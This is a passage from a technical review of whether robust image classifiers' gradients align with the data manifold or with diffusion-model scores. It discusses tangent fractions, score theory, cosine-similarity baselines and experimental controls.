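A more serious problem, raised earlier, is that a smooth gradient can score above chance even if it is unrelated to the particular image. The shape of the code makes this likely. For the X-rays, Bordt and colleagues' encoder produces a grid of 28 × 32 positions with eight numbers at each. Each 8 × 8 block of pixels therefore gets eight numbers, and the tangent space is roughly eight adjustable patterns per block. If these patterns are mostly gradual changes in brightness, any gradient that varies gradually from pixel to pixel will have a high tangent fraction.

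Suppose the 144 tangent directions on CIFAR-10 all lie within the n smoothest of the 3,072 dimensions. A random vector confined to those n dimensions then has a tangent fraction of about √(144/n). For n = 1,975, about two thirds of the dimensions, the fraction is 0.27, which matches the ordinary gradient. For n = 576, about a fifth, it is 0.50, which matches the top of the range for robust gradients. The smoothing account would therefore also predict the CIFAR-10 fractions if averaging over noise makes gradients smoother across pixels.

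Several controls could separate the manifold from smoothness:

- **A fixed smooth subspace.** The 49 lowest spatial frequencies in each of the three colour channels give 147 directions that are the same for every image.
- **An untrained decoder.** With the same architecture but random weights, its tangent space reflects the smoothness built into the network and nothing learned from data.
- **Another image's tangent space.** This is the stricter baseline suggested earlier.
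- **A range of code lengths.** If only a few dimensions matter, R should fall once k exceeds their number.

If adversarial training raises the fraction about as much in the first three subspaces as in the image's own tangent space, the rise isn't evidence for the off-manifold account. If the rise is clearly larger in the image's own tangent space, smoothness alone can't explain it.

Neither Bordt and colleagues nor Srinivas and colleagues report any of these controls. Bordt and colleagues compare the fractions with random vectors and use one k per dataset. Srinivas and colleagues repeat their measurements with ten random seeds and several perturbation sizes, but also use a single k. The closest existing measurement is a metric by Li and colleagues that Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues describe. It sums the cosines between the gradient and the main directions of variation in the whole dataset,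 found by principal component analysis. Li and colleagues intended these directions as an estimate of the manifold, but the directions are the same for every image and, for photographs, are mostly smooth patterns. The metric could therefore serve as a baseline for tangent spaces estimated separately for each image.

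## What a diffusion model's score looks like near the data

A tangent space contains every direction along the manifold, so it doesn't determine which one a gradient should follow. The score account is more specific because it predicts one vector at each image. For photographs, that vector has to come from a diffusion model.

### From a denoiser to a score

The central part of a diffusion model is a denoiser D. Each training step adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of a clean image x₀, then gives D the noisy image x and σ. The loss is the squared distance between D's output and x₀. Many clean images could have produced the same x, so the best possible output is their average, weighted by how probable each one is given x.

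This average determines the score:

$$\nabla_x\log p(x;\sigma)=\frac{D(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

where p(x;σ) is the density of the noisy images. Srinivas and colleagues take the formula from a 2022 paper by Karras, Aittala and colleagues on the design of diffusion models. It follows in three steps:

1. The density p(x;σ) is the average, over all clean images x₀, of a Gaussian centred at x₀ and evaluated at x.
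2. Differentiating one of these Gaussians with respect to x multiplies it by (x₀ − x)/σ².
3. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. This division turns the average into a weighted mean of (x₀ − x)/σ², in which the weights are the probabilities of the clean images given x. The weighted mean of x₀ is D(x,σ).

The score points from a noisy image toward its denoised version. It describes the distribution of noisy images, not clean ones, and changes with the noise level σ.

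Suppose, as a simplified model, that images are sums of independent Gaussian patterns, and that one pattern has variance v across the dataset. If a clean photograph deviates from the average by a along that pattern, its score along the pattern at noise level σ is −a/(v + σ²). Broad areas of light and shade vary a lot between photographs, so v is large and the score is small. Fine detail has a small v, so the score is close to −a/σ² and looks like the photograph's edges and texture with the sign reversed. This is only a rough guide, because a real denoiser can recognise and keep some edges. Still, any gradient that traces edges could resemble such a score, whatever causes it to trace them.

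### Standing in for the Bayes-optimal gradient

Srinivas and colleagues wanted to compare robust gradients with those of the Bayes-optimal classifier. Nobody has this classifier for photographs, so they use the conditional score instead, "as both lie on the same data manifold". They acknowledge that this is an approximation.

They set σ to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for ImageNet-64, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. Diffusion models of this kind usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1, in which case these values of σ equal 64 and 153 grey levels out of 255. They chose σ by looking for the score estimates with the best perceptual quality, before comparing any with a classifier's gradients. Choosing σ first prevented them from tuning it to favour their result. But choosing it by perceptual quality selects a reference that looks meaningful to people, and gradients that look meaningful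 may resemble such a reference under any of the four accounts.

They argue that both vectors lie on the manifold. They call the conditional scores tangent to the data manifold "by definition", because the distribution of each class's images defines the manifold. They conclude that the posterior gradient must be tangent too, because it is a linear combination of the conditional scores.

Even if both vectors are tangent to the data manifold, one may be a poor substitute for the other. Srinivas and colleagues estimated 128-dimensional tangent spaces for CIFAR-10, and two unrelated vectors in such a space typically have a cosine of about 0.09 in absolute value. The two tangent vectors could also point in opposite directions.

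The "by definition" step is also doubtful. Earlier in the paper, Srinivas and colleagues point out that the class densities are zero or undefined away from the manifold, and they introduce a blurred distribution to solve this. A blurred density falls with distance from the manifold, so its gradient generally has a component normal to the manifold at any point off it.

### Just off the manifold, the score is normal

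Stanczuk and colleagues prove that this normal part dominates as the noise level goes to zero. They assume that the data lie on a smooth manifold of finite size, with a smooth density along it that stays above some positive constant. Their result holds at any fixed point x that is off the manifold but close enough to have a single nearest manifold point. In this limit, the cosine between the score at x and the direction from x to that nearest point goes to 1, and the ratio of the score's tangent part to its normal part goes to zero.

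By the denoiser formula, the score at x points along a weighted average of the vectors from x to all the points of the manifold, with nearer points weighted more. When there is very little noise, almost all the weight is on points close to the nearest one. The line from x to the nearest point is perpendicular to the manifold, so the score is nearly perpendicular to it too.

The normal part dominates the score at small σ because it grows as σ shrinks, while the tangent part doesn't. If x lies a distance r from the manifold, the normal part has length about r/σ². The tangent part stays close to the gradient of the log density along the manifold. A noisy copy of an image typically lies about σ√(d − k) from the manifold, so the normal part of its score has length about √(d − k)/σ. For CIFAR-10 with k = 128 and σ = 0.01, that is about 5,400.

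This doesn't directly refute the premise of Srinivas and colleagues, whose noise level on CIFAR-10 was 50 times higher. They also don't mention adding noise to an image before denoising it, which suggests that they evaluated the score at clean images. A clean photograph is closer to the manifold than a noisy copy, but probably not exactly on it. Rounding pixel values to 256 grey levels alone moves a CIFAR-10 image about 0.12 away from a smooth manifold. This displacement gives the score a component normal to the manifold of about 1,200 at σ = 0.01, but only about 0.5 at σ = 0.5.

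Using clean images creates a different problem, because the training images for a CIFAR-10 denoiser at σ = 0.5 contain noise with a length of about 28 and are almost never noise-free. The denoiser's output for a clean image is therefore an extrapolation, and the proof that D gives the score applies only to an ideal denoiser.

### Counting dimensions with singular values

Stanczuk and colleagues use their theorem to estimate a manifold's dimension. Their method works at one data point x₀ at a time:

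1. Draw 4d noisy copies of x₀ at a very low noise level.
2. Compute the diffusion model's score at each copy and make these vectors the columns of a matrix.
3. Compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the scores extend in each of d perpendicular directions.
4. Sort the values and find the largest drop. The directions before the drop span the normal space, and the number of directions after it is the estimate of k.

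They repeat this at many data points and keep the highest estimate, because score errors and the manifold's curvature affect some points more than others.

For spheres of 10 and 50 dimensions placed in a 100-dimensional space, the method gave estimates of 11 and 51. These are close, but they are weak evidence that the diffusion model had found the sphere. A sphere of dimension k lies inside a flat subspace of dimension k + 1, and the model might have found only that subspace. A standard linear method also gave 11 and 51.

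A harder test used the curve (sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t), which has one dimension but bends through all 100 dimensions of the space. The diffusion estimate of its dimension was 1, while the linear method gave 98. On the images of squares with varying brightness described earlier, the diffusion estimates were 11, 22 and 100 for true dimensions of 10, 20 and 100. So the scores of trained diffusion models, not just ideal ones, are mostly normal to the manifold at low noise.

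Stanczuk and colleagues only count the directions after the drop, but these directions also estimate the tangent space at x₀. One could use them to compute a classifier's tangent fraction without an autoencoder and without choosing k in advance. This would take a lot of compute, at 12,288 score evaluations for each CIFAR-10 image.

### On-support and orthogonal parts

At moderate noise neither part of the score is negligible. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data*, give formulas for both. Their noising process also shrinks the image, but without this shrinking, the formula for data on a flat subspace is

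$$\nabla_x\log p(x;\sigma)=\underbrace{\frac{D(x,\sigma)-Px}{\sigma^2}}_{\text{on-support}}+\underbrace{\frac{Px-x}{\sigma^2}}_{\text{orthogonal}}$$

where P projects onto the subspace and D is the ideal denoiser. The orthogonal part pulls x straight back to the subspace. It depends only on where x is, and not on how the data are distributed within the subspace. The on-support part moves x along the subspace towards more probable images.

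For a curved manifold and low noise, Zhang and colleagues replace Px by the nearest point on the manifold. The split has the same form, but an additional term that depends on the curvature makes the two parts no longer perpendicular. The on-support part may not be tangent to the manifold either. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a sphere of dimension k and radius r, and consider a point on it. The ideal denoiser averages over nearby points of the sphere, and because the sphere curves, their average lies slightly inside it. The orthogonal part is zero here, so the whole score is the on-support part, which points straight at the centre, perpendicular to the sphere. Its length is about k/(2r) at low noise, or 25 for a 50-dimensional sphere of radius 1.

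With high noise, no single tangent space describes the score. Zhang and colleagues divide the manifold into patches and approximate each one by its own tangent space. The score is then a sum of contributions from all the patches, each weighted by the probability that the noisy image came from that patch. The low-noise description requires the typical length of the noise to be smaller than the manifold's reach, the distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the manifold. No one knows the reach of the photograph manifold, but noise of 64 grey levels per pixel may well exceed it. If so, the question of whether the score at σ = 0.5 is tangent at x may not have a useful answer.

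### Two classes on a line

An example in two dimensions shows how the conditional score and the posterior gradient come apart. All clean images lie exactly on the x₁ axis, which is the manifold. There are two equally common classes, with Gaussian distributions along the axis that have means of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Adding noise raises the variance along the axis to 0.25 + σ² and creates a variance of σ² across it. The conditional score of class +1 at (x₁, x₂) is therefore

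$$\left(\frac{1-x_1}{0.25+\sigma^2},\;-\frac{x_2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The table evaluates this and the other candidate references at the point (1.2, 0.1).

| Quantity at (1.2, 0.1) | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Denoised point, class +1 | (1.19, 0) | (1.04, 0) |
| Conditional score, class +1 | (−0.77, −10) | (−0.16, −0.10) |
| Conditional score, class −1 | (−8.46, −10) | (−1.76, −0.10) |
| Unconditional score | (−0.77, −10) | (−0.36, −0.10) |
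| Posterior gradient, class +1 | (0.00075, 0) | (0.20, 0) |
| Cosine between the conditional score and posterior gradient of class +1 | −0.08 | −0.85 |

At σ = 0.1, the conditional score points almost straight down toward the axis, as the theorem of Stanczuk and colleagues suggests, and is nearly perpendicular to the posterior gradient. At σ = 1, the score is mostly tangent, as Srinivas and colleagues assume, but it points nearly opposite to the vector it is supposed to replace.

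The signs differ because the conditional score points towards more typical members of class +1, and x₁ = 1.2 is past that class's centre. The posterior gradient points away from class −1, so it is always along (1, 0). If x₁ were 0.8, the cosines would be +0.08 and +0.85. At (1.2, 0), which is on the manifold, both vectors are tangent to it and their cosine is −1 at every noise level. The score is therefore not necessarily a good proxy, even when both vectors are tangent to the manifold.

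### Dividing by the overall density

In the table, the score's second coordinate is the same for both classes and for the data as a whole. Bordt and colleagues discuss this shared part in an appendix, where they concede that their assumption of data spread uniformly around the manifold may be unrealistic. If the density instead falls off like a Gaussian, the conditional scores in their model are tangent to the manifold only at points exactly on it. Elsewhere, the scores also have a component normal to the manifold, which depends on the distance to the manifold but not on the class, and which can dominate.

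They therefore propose that the logits should match

$$\log\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(x)}$$

up to a constant factor. The gradient of this expression is the posterior gradient, in which the shared normal part cancels. This repairs the argument of Srinivas and colleagues in part, since the Bayes-optimal gradient can be tangent even when none of the scores in the linear combination are.

When the classes share a flat subspace, the orthogonal parts of their scores cancel exactly at every noise level, because the orthogonal part in Zhang and colleagues' formula doesn't depend on the class. Curvature can leave a small remainder, because the classes occupy different parts of the manifold. When the classes lie on separate manifolds, as in the concentric spheres task, the orthogonal parts differ and should not cancel.

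The difference between the conditional and unconditional scores is hard to estimate when σ is small. At σ = 0.1 in the example, both scores have a length of about 10, but they differ by only 0.00075. A 1% error in the normal part of either score would be more than 100 times larger than that difference. At σ = 1, the same relative error would be 0.001, while the difference is 0.20.

Subtracting the score of class −1 from that of class +1 avoids much of this problem. The result is (7.69, 0) at σ = 0.1 and (1.6, 0) at σ = 1. It points in the same direction as the posterior gradient but lacks the factor that approaches zero as the classifier becomes confident. The corresponding quantity in a classifier is the gradient of the difference between two logits, which doesn't depend on g, the arbitrary function that one can add to every logit.

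### Comparing with the unconditional score

For their main CIFAR-10 results, Srinivas and colleagues compared an unconditional diffusion model's score with the sum of the logit gradients over all ten classes. On the two ImageNet datasets, they compared a conditional model's score with the gradient of the predicted class's logit, after shrinking full-size ImageNet photographs to 64 × 64 pixels.

As explained earlier, the classifier's counterpart of the unconditional score is the probability-weighted mean of the logit gradients. A plain sum is a different vector because it weights every class equally. On an image that the network confidently classifies as a dog, the weighted mean is almost entirely the gradient for "dog", while nine of the ten terms in the plain sum are gradients for other classes. Plain gradient descent with weight decay also pushes this sum towards zero, as shown earlier,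 so its direction may depend on whatever small remainder is left.

Either combination also depends on g, so comparing it with the unconditional score tests the part of the logits that classification doesn't determine. A match would be interesting because minimizing the loss doesn't require it, but it would not show that the network had learned the right class probabilities.

Srinivas and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with a conditional diffusion model and the predicted class's logit, and found no qualitative difference. In the two-class example, the conditional and unconditional scores are nearly the same at low noise because the shared part dominates both. Srinivas and colleagues had conditional and unconditional models for CIFAR-10, so they could have subtracted one score from the other, but they report only the separate comparisons.

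### How much noise to use

Lower noise stays closer to the clean data, but a finite number of images limits how far the noise can usefully be reduced. In *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data*, George, Veiga and Macris (2025) study two Gaussian classes on a low-dimensional surface. They compute the score exactly from the training samples instead of training a network. Below a certain noise level, this score at a noisy training sample points to the original sample and contains no information about the surface between samples.

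For n samples on a flat surface of dimension k, their formula gives this level as 1/√(n^{2/k} − 1) times the data's standard deviation along each direction of the surface. With 50,000 samples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, this is 0.72 standard deviations for k = 20 and 2.3 for k = 128. These figures are rough, because the formula assumes very high dimensions and equal variation in every direction. But they suggest that a trained model's score at low noise depends heavily on how its network fills the gaps between training images. A network that reproduced the exact score of its training set would generate only copies of the training images.

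Noise can also be too strong. George and colleagues find a higher noise level, comparable to the distance between the class centres, above which the process that turns noise into images no longer distinguishes the two classes. Above this level, an ideal conditional denoiser returns something close to the average image of its class, whatever the input. The conditional score then approaches (class average − x)/σ². This is largely the image with its sign reversed, so a classifier gradient could resemble the score at very high noise because it aligns with the image, as the margin account predicts.

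### The reference that each account needs

The accounts require different comparisons. The score account appears three times in the table because it can be about one logit, all the logits together, or the class probabilities.

| Account | Classifier gradient | Reference | Noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, for one logit | Logit of one class | Conditional score | As low as the diffusion model allows |
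| Score, for the overall density | Probability-weighted mean of the logit gradients | Unconditional score | As low as the diffusion model allows |
| Score, for class probabilities | Posterior gradient, or gradient of a difference between two logits | Difference of the corresponding scores | Low, but high enough to estimate the difference |
| Smoothing | Posterior gradient | Difference of scores | The noise that the classifier averages over |
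| Off-manifold | Posterior gradient | Tangent space, or the difference of scores if the classes share a manifold | None for the tangent space; low for the difference |
| Margin | Logit of the predicted class | The image itself | None |

For a classifier trained on noisy images, σ should equal the standard deviation of the training noise, with both expressed on the same pixel scale. Adversarial training sets a perturbation radius but no noise level, so a study of it should report the similarity over a range of σ. If the smoothing account is right, the best-matching σ should increase as robust training gets stronger.

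The conditional score would be most informative at slightly noisy images, but Srinivas and colleagues apparently didn't use it there. If a logit is a log density of slightly blurred data, its gradient just off the manifold should be long and mostly normal to the manifold, pointing back to the clean image. On the off-manifold account, the gradient should stay mostly tangent. One could test this by adding a little noise to the generated digits of MNIST32, whose tangent spaces are known exactly, and measuring the logit gradient against those spaces again.

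## Cosine similarity between classifier gradients and scores

After choosing a classifier output, a reference score and a noise level, one still needs a number for how closely the two vectors agree. The natural choice is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

where u is the classifier's gradient and v is the reference direction. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Unlike the tangent fraction, it depends on sign, so one has to reverse a loss gradient before comparing it with a score.

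The cosine ignores length, so it can miss large errors. Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation*, trained a classifier on two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, for which they could compute the true posterior gradient. The average Euclidean distance between the classifier's gradient and the true one was about 0.19. Multiplying the classifier's gradient by a constant, a common way to make a diffusion model follow a class more closely, raised this distance to about 2.7 but can't have changed the cosine. Ignoring length is mostly an advantage for the accounts compared here, because they concern direction and a posterior gradient's length depends heavily on the classifier's confidence.

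### What unrelated vectors score

The cosine between a fixed vector and a random unit vector in d dimensions is the random vector's coordinate along the fixed one. This coordinate has mean zero and its square averages 1/d, as in the chance value of the tangent fraction, so the cosine's standard deviation is 1/√d, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the same result for text embeddings with 768 entries, which gives a standard deviation of 0.036, and treats cosines beyond three standard deviations as significant.

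That threshold would be far too lenient for images. *Axis Tour* (2024), also about embeddings, states that the formula requires the entries to be independent with mean zero, and that no single product of entries may dominate the sum. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent, and neither are neighbouring entries of a smooth gradient.

To see how much this matters, suppose u and v are unrelated but vary in the same way, with variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the same principal directions. The product of their coordinates along direction i has mean zero and variance λᵢ², so the variance of u·v is the sum of the λᵢ². The squared length of each vector is about the sum of the λᵢ. Dividing gives

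$$\text{variance of the cosine}\approx\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}=\frac{1}{d_{\text{eff}}}$$

where d_eff is called the effective dimension. It equals d if all the variances are equal, and is much smaller if a few directions dominate. An effective dimension of 50 gives a standard deviation of 0.14, nearly eight times the value for white noise.

An effective dimension of 50 is realistic for images. In photographs, the variance at each spatial frequency is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the frequency. For 32 × 32 greyscale images that follow this pattern exactly, excluding overall brightness, the effective dimension is about 70 and the standard deviation of the cosine similarity is 0.12.

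Cosines between measured gradients also vary more than cosines between white-noise vectors. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compares input gradients of different functions of one CIFAR-10 network on 1,000 correctly classified images. For two scores used to detect adversarial examples, the median cosine was 0.021, and the middle half of the values ran from −0.102 to 0.143, a range about ten times as wide as for white noise. Part of this spread may be real agreement or conflict, because both gradients come from the same network.

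If one vector is smooth and the other is white noise, the standard deviation of their cosine similarity is again 1/√d. Even if both gradients are unrelated to the score, the cosines between an ordinary network's noisy gradient and a smooth score would therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.018 around zero, while those for a robust network's smooth gradient could have one of 0.12 or more. Averaging absolute cosines would then make the robust network look several times better aligned. Averaging signed cosines avoids this, as long as the gradients and scores don't share a component that is the same for every image.

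Concentration in a few pixels has a similar effect. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that robust classifiers' gradients have many more near-zero entries than those of ordinary classifiers, and criticizes the cosine over the full gradient for treating every pixel as active. The near-zero entries contribute little to the cosine, but they change its chance level. If a gradient and a score are both confined to the same 300 of the 3,072 values, the cosine between them has a standard deviation of 0.058 by chance, even without any smoothness.

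A baseline changes the conclusion in a study by Salvatore and colleagues. They measured how closely the main directions of variation in natural images overlap with those of the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. The overlap rose almost linearly with the number of directions included, but so did the overlap for random directions. For an equal number of directions, the overlap was at chance for ordinary networks and only slightly above chance for the most robust ones.

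### Controls

The simplest control is to compare the gradient at each image with the score at a different image of the same class, and subtract the average cosine similarity of these shuffled pairs from that of the matching pairs. The subtraction removes any agreement that comes from a shared average pattern. Repeating the comparison with images from other classes separates the agreement specific to the class from the agreement specific to the image.

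Frequency-matched noise measures the effect of smoothness on its own. A Fourier transform writes the gradient as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. Keeping the amplitudes but drawing new random phases produces a pattern that is as smooth as the gradient but has no edges in particular places. If A_f and B_f are the amplitudes of a greyscale gradient and score at frequency f, the cosine after this randomisation has mean zero and standard deviation

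$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_f A_f^2B_f^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_f A_f^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_f B_f^2}}$$

This gives each image its own chance level without estimating any covariance. For colour images, one would apply the same random phase shift to all three channels to preserve the correlations between them.

Another option is to remove the smoothness by whitening, which divides each vector's coordinate along every principal direction by the standard deviation in that direction, √λᵢ. All directions then count equally, and the cosine similarities between unrelated vectors again have a spread of 1/√d. Whitening also amplifies errors. A direction with a ten-thousandth of the largest variance is scaled up 100 times relative to the direction with the largest variance, and most of what the networks produce along it may be noise. Adding a small constant to every λᵢ limits this amplification.

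The gradients need whitening, not the photographs. Whitening the photographs would exaggerate the smooth directions further because, by the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the whitened image is the original gradient multiplied by the square root of the images' covariance matrix.

None of these controls rules out agreement that arises because both vectors resemble the photograph. A low-noise score looks partly like the photograph's fine detail with the sign reversed, so a gradient that traces edges for some other reason could agree with the score when both come from the same image, but not when the images are shuffled. One can test this by splitting the photograph into several frequency bands, removing the part of each vector that lies along these band components, and comparing what is left. If little agreement remains, the margin account explains the result as well as the score account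 does.

### A ceiling from two diffusion models

A diffusion model's score contains errors, so even a perfect gradient would not reach a cosine of 1 with it. Training a second diffusion model independently gives an estimate of the highest value one could expect. Suppose each model's output is the true score s plus an error e, and that the errors have equal lengths and are perpendicular to s and to each other. The cosine between the two models is then

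$$r=\frac{\|s\|^2}{\|s\|^2+\|e\|^2}$$

while the cosine between either model and the true score is √r. The ceiling is therefore √r rather than r. If two models agree at 0.60, a perfect gradient would score 0.77, and a measured cosine of 0.50 would correspond to a true one of 0.65.

Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for a different purpose in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*. They trained 15 networks on separate sets of 1,024 small greyscale face photographs and compared their outputs on the same noisy images. Each network predicts the added noise, and this prediction points in the opposite direction to the network's estimate of the score. The cosine between two networks' predictions therefore equals the cosine between their score estimates.

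Agreement was highest early in training. It then declined while the error on new images was still falling, because each network had become biased toward its own training images. From then on, agreement also depended on whether the image came from one of the training sets. A ceiling for classifier gradients should therefore come from models trained on separate images and tested on images from neither training set. Two models trained on the same images could share errors, which would make the ceiling look too high.

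The difference between the conditional and unconditional scores needs its own ceiling. The two scores have a large component in common, so two models can match closely on that component and still give different values for the difference.

### Published values are few

No one appears to have published cosines between the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers and diffusion-model scores on photographs, including in work from 2025 and 2026. Srinivas and colleagues had both vectors but compared them with the perceptual measure LPIPS. Ganz and colleagues trained classifiers to increase this cosine but do not report the resulting values. The closest published figures are from Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues, who measured small cosines between classifier gradients and the direction towards the nearest image of another class.

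*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares hidden activations instead of gradients. It measures whether images with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in another. Among publicly available robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, the more robust ones tended to be more similar to a diffusion model. The paper acknowledges that the more robust classifiers are also more accurate on clean images, which could explain the trend.

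Another possible explanation is that a classifier resembles a diffusion model because it learned from that model's images. Many of the best robust classifiers were trained on large numbers of synthetic images, and at least one training method used images from the same diffusion model. The same problem would affect gradient cosines, so a fair comparison needs robust classifiers trained only on real photographs.

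### Accurate probabilities with inaccurate gradients

Kawar and colleagues argued in 2022 that cross-entropy training does not guarantee that a classifier's input gradients are correct. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu prove this in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) and show what else is needed. They measure the error in the class probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. They measure the error in the posterior gradient by its average squared distance from the true gradient.

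Their counterexample, like Srinivas and Fleuret's, adds a rapid, shallow wave. The input has 50 dimensions, but only x₁ affects the class. The true probability of class 1 is 0.5 + 0.3 tanh(x₁). Wherever this is below 0.7, the classifier multiplies it by 1 + sin(nx₁)/n. As n rose from 10 to 1,000, the divergence fell from about 2 × 10⁻³ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, but the squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.343. When the wave's height was 1/√n instead of 1/n, the divergence still fell, but the gradient error rose from about 4 to about 300.

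The cosine in this example is always 1 or −1, because both gradients lie along x₁. The wave has height 1/n and changes the slope of the log-probability by up to about 1, while the true slope never exceeds 2/3. For large n, the classifier's gradient points opposite to the true gradient at more than a quarter of the points where the wave applies, even though the probabilities there are almost perfect. An average cosine would not show this, so studies should report the whole distribution of cosines.

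Sahu and colleagues also prove that if the classifier is about as smooth as the true class probabilities of noisy data, a divergence of ε² limits the squared gradient error to the order of dε at a fixed noise level, ignoring logarithmic factors. They show that the dependence on ε can't be improved, so halving the squared error may require cutting the divergence to a quarter. They caution that some of their smoothness conditions may not hold for typical deep networks. The theorem also limits the absolute error, not the cosine, so it guarantees little about the cosine for images where the true posterior gradient is very short.

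This makes the smoothing and score accounts hard to tell apart for a classifier trained on noisy images. If robust training smooths the network and the probabilities stay accurate, the posterior gradient must approach the difference of scores, and a high cosine would then support both accounts. In the crescents experiment of Chao and colleagues, adding a loss that fits the classifier's gradient to the true one reduced the gradient's average error from about 0.19 to 0.05, so ordinary training on noisy data had left much of that error uncorrected.

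### Stability of gradients during guidance

Classifier guidance, which Kawar and colleagues used, steers a diffusion model by adding a classifier's posterior gradient at each denoising step. In *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) measured the cosine similarity between gradients at consecutive steps for two classifiers of the same architecture, one trained on clean images and the other on images with the diffusion model's noise. They call the second one robust, although it had no adversarial training. Each image showed one of four kinds of sports ball on a white background.

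Successive gradients of the noise-trained classifier had a high cosine similarity throughout the process, while those of the ordinary classifier were almost perpendicular for most of it. Vaeth and colleagues then tried two remedies. They applied the classifier to the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean image, and they smoothed the gradients over steps with the Adam optimiser's running averages. The table gives the share of generated images that the guiding classifier assigned to the intended class, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID).

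| Guidance | Noise-trained: recognised | Noise-trained: FID | Ordinary: recognised | Ordinary: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 96.88% | 26.6 | 15.63% | 126.5 |
| Denoising first | 81.25% | 38.1 | 39.06% | 103.3 |
| Running averages | 92.19% | 26.6 | 15.63% | 127.5 |
| Both | 78.13% | 34.5 | 85.94% | 24.3 |

Running averages alone made the ordinary classifier's gradients more stable, but the images were as bad as before. Gradients can agree from step to step and still point in the wrong direction, so measuring the cosine similarity between steps can't replace measuring it against a score. The figures are also rough, because each setting has only 64 images and the classifier used for guidance was also used to evaluate the results.

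*Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to photographs of faces. The ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the noise steps. Stability was measured as the length of the change in the gradient divided by the length of the change in the image. This ratio was much lower for the noise-trained classifier. Denoising the image before classifying it narrowed the gap, and adding a long running average nearly closed it for the less noisy half of the steps.

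They interpret this ratio as showing whether neighbouring gradients point in similar directions, but it also depends on the gradients' length. Shrinking every gradient to a tenth of its length would cut the ratio to a tenth without changing any direction. Robust training tends to shorten gradients, so robust classifiers would do better on this measure even if their gradients varied just as much in direction.

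The gradients of adversarially trained networks can also change direction sharply during an attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports the cosine between successive gradients. At the first step, it averaged 0.758 for a network trained with a radius of 0.1, but only 0.198 for one trained with a radius of 0.2.

### Training gradients towards chosen directions

Measuring a cosine in finished networks can't show what causes what. Ganz and colleagues intervened by training for the cosine directly. Their loss is

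$$\mathcal{L}(x,y)+\lambda\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\,r_c(x)\big)\Big]$$

where 𝓛 is the cross-entropy, f_c is the logit of class c, C is the number of classes, r_c(x) is the target direction for that class at image x, and λ is the weight of the alignment term. As mentioned earlier, the network sees no perturbed images.

They tried four kinds of target. Three are crude and point from x to a picture representing class c:

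- one arbitrary training image of the class, the same for every x
- the average of all training images of the class
- the training image of the class that is nearest to x, from a limited sample

The fourth target is the conditional score minus the unconditional score. Ganz and colleagues trained a single diffusion model to produce both, using an extra label meaning "no class given", so they did not have to match the scales of two models. They chose a medium noise level because the difference had little to do with the image at high noise and looked meaningless at low noise.

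The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Training | λ | Clean images | Attack, Euclidean length 0.5 | Attack, 8/255 per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| One image per class | 0.2 | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Class mean | 0.2 | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
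| Nearest neighbour | 0.2 | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Score difference | 1.5 | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean radius 0.5 | – | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 per pixel value | – | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Score targets came within six percentage points of adversarial training against the Euclidean attack used in that training. When the attack's length was doubled to 1, score targets did better, at 30.43% compared with 18.81%. They also did better on STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images, at 65.96% compared with 46.04%. Class-mean targets also beat adversarial training there, at 58.90%.

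Ganz and colleagues also varied λ while using the score targets. A larger λ made the network more robust, and made images altered to raise one class's probability look more like that class. They judged the resemblance by eye, so the sweep doesn't show how robustness depends on the cosine similarity.

The weights complicate the comparison between targets because each kind of target had its own best λ. The best λ for the score targets was 7.5 times as large as for the crude ones, and 30 times as large on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On the vision transformer, the score targets gave 61.02% under the Euclidean attack, while the crude ones gave between 13.73% and 15.47%. Ganz and colleagues suggest that better targets should get a higher weight. That is reasonable, but part of the advantage may then come from the stronger constraint rather than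 the direction. Sweeping λ for every kind of target would separate the two effects.

### Why crude targets work

The class-mean target is itself an exact score, though of a very simple distribution. If the images of class y were spread around their mean μ_y with the same variance s² in every direction, then

$$\log p(x\mid y)=-\frac{\|x-\mu_y\|^2}{2s^2}+\text{constant},\qquad \nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)=\frac{\mu_y-x}{s^2}$$

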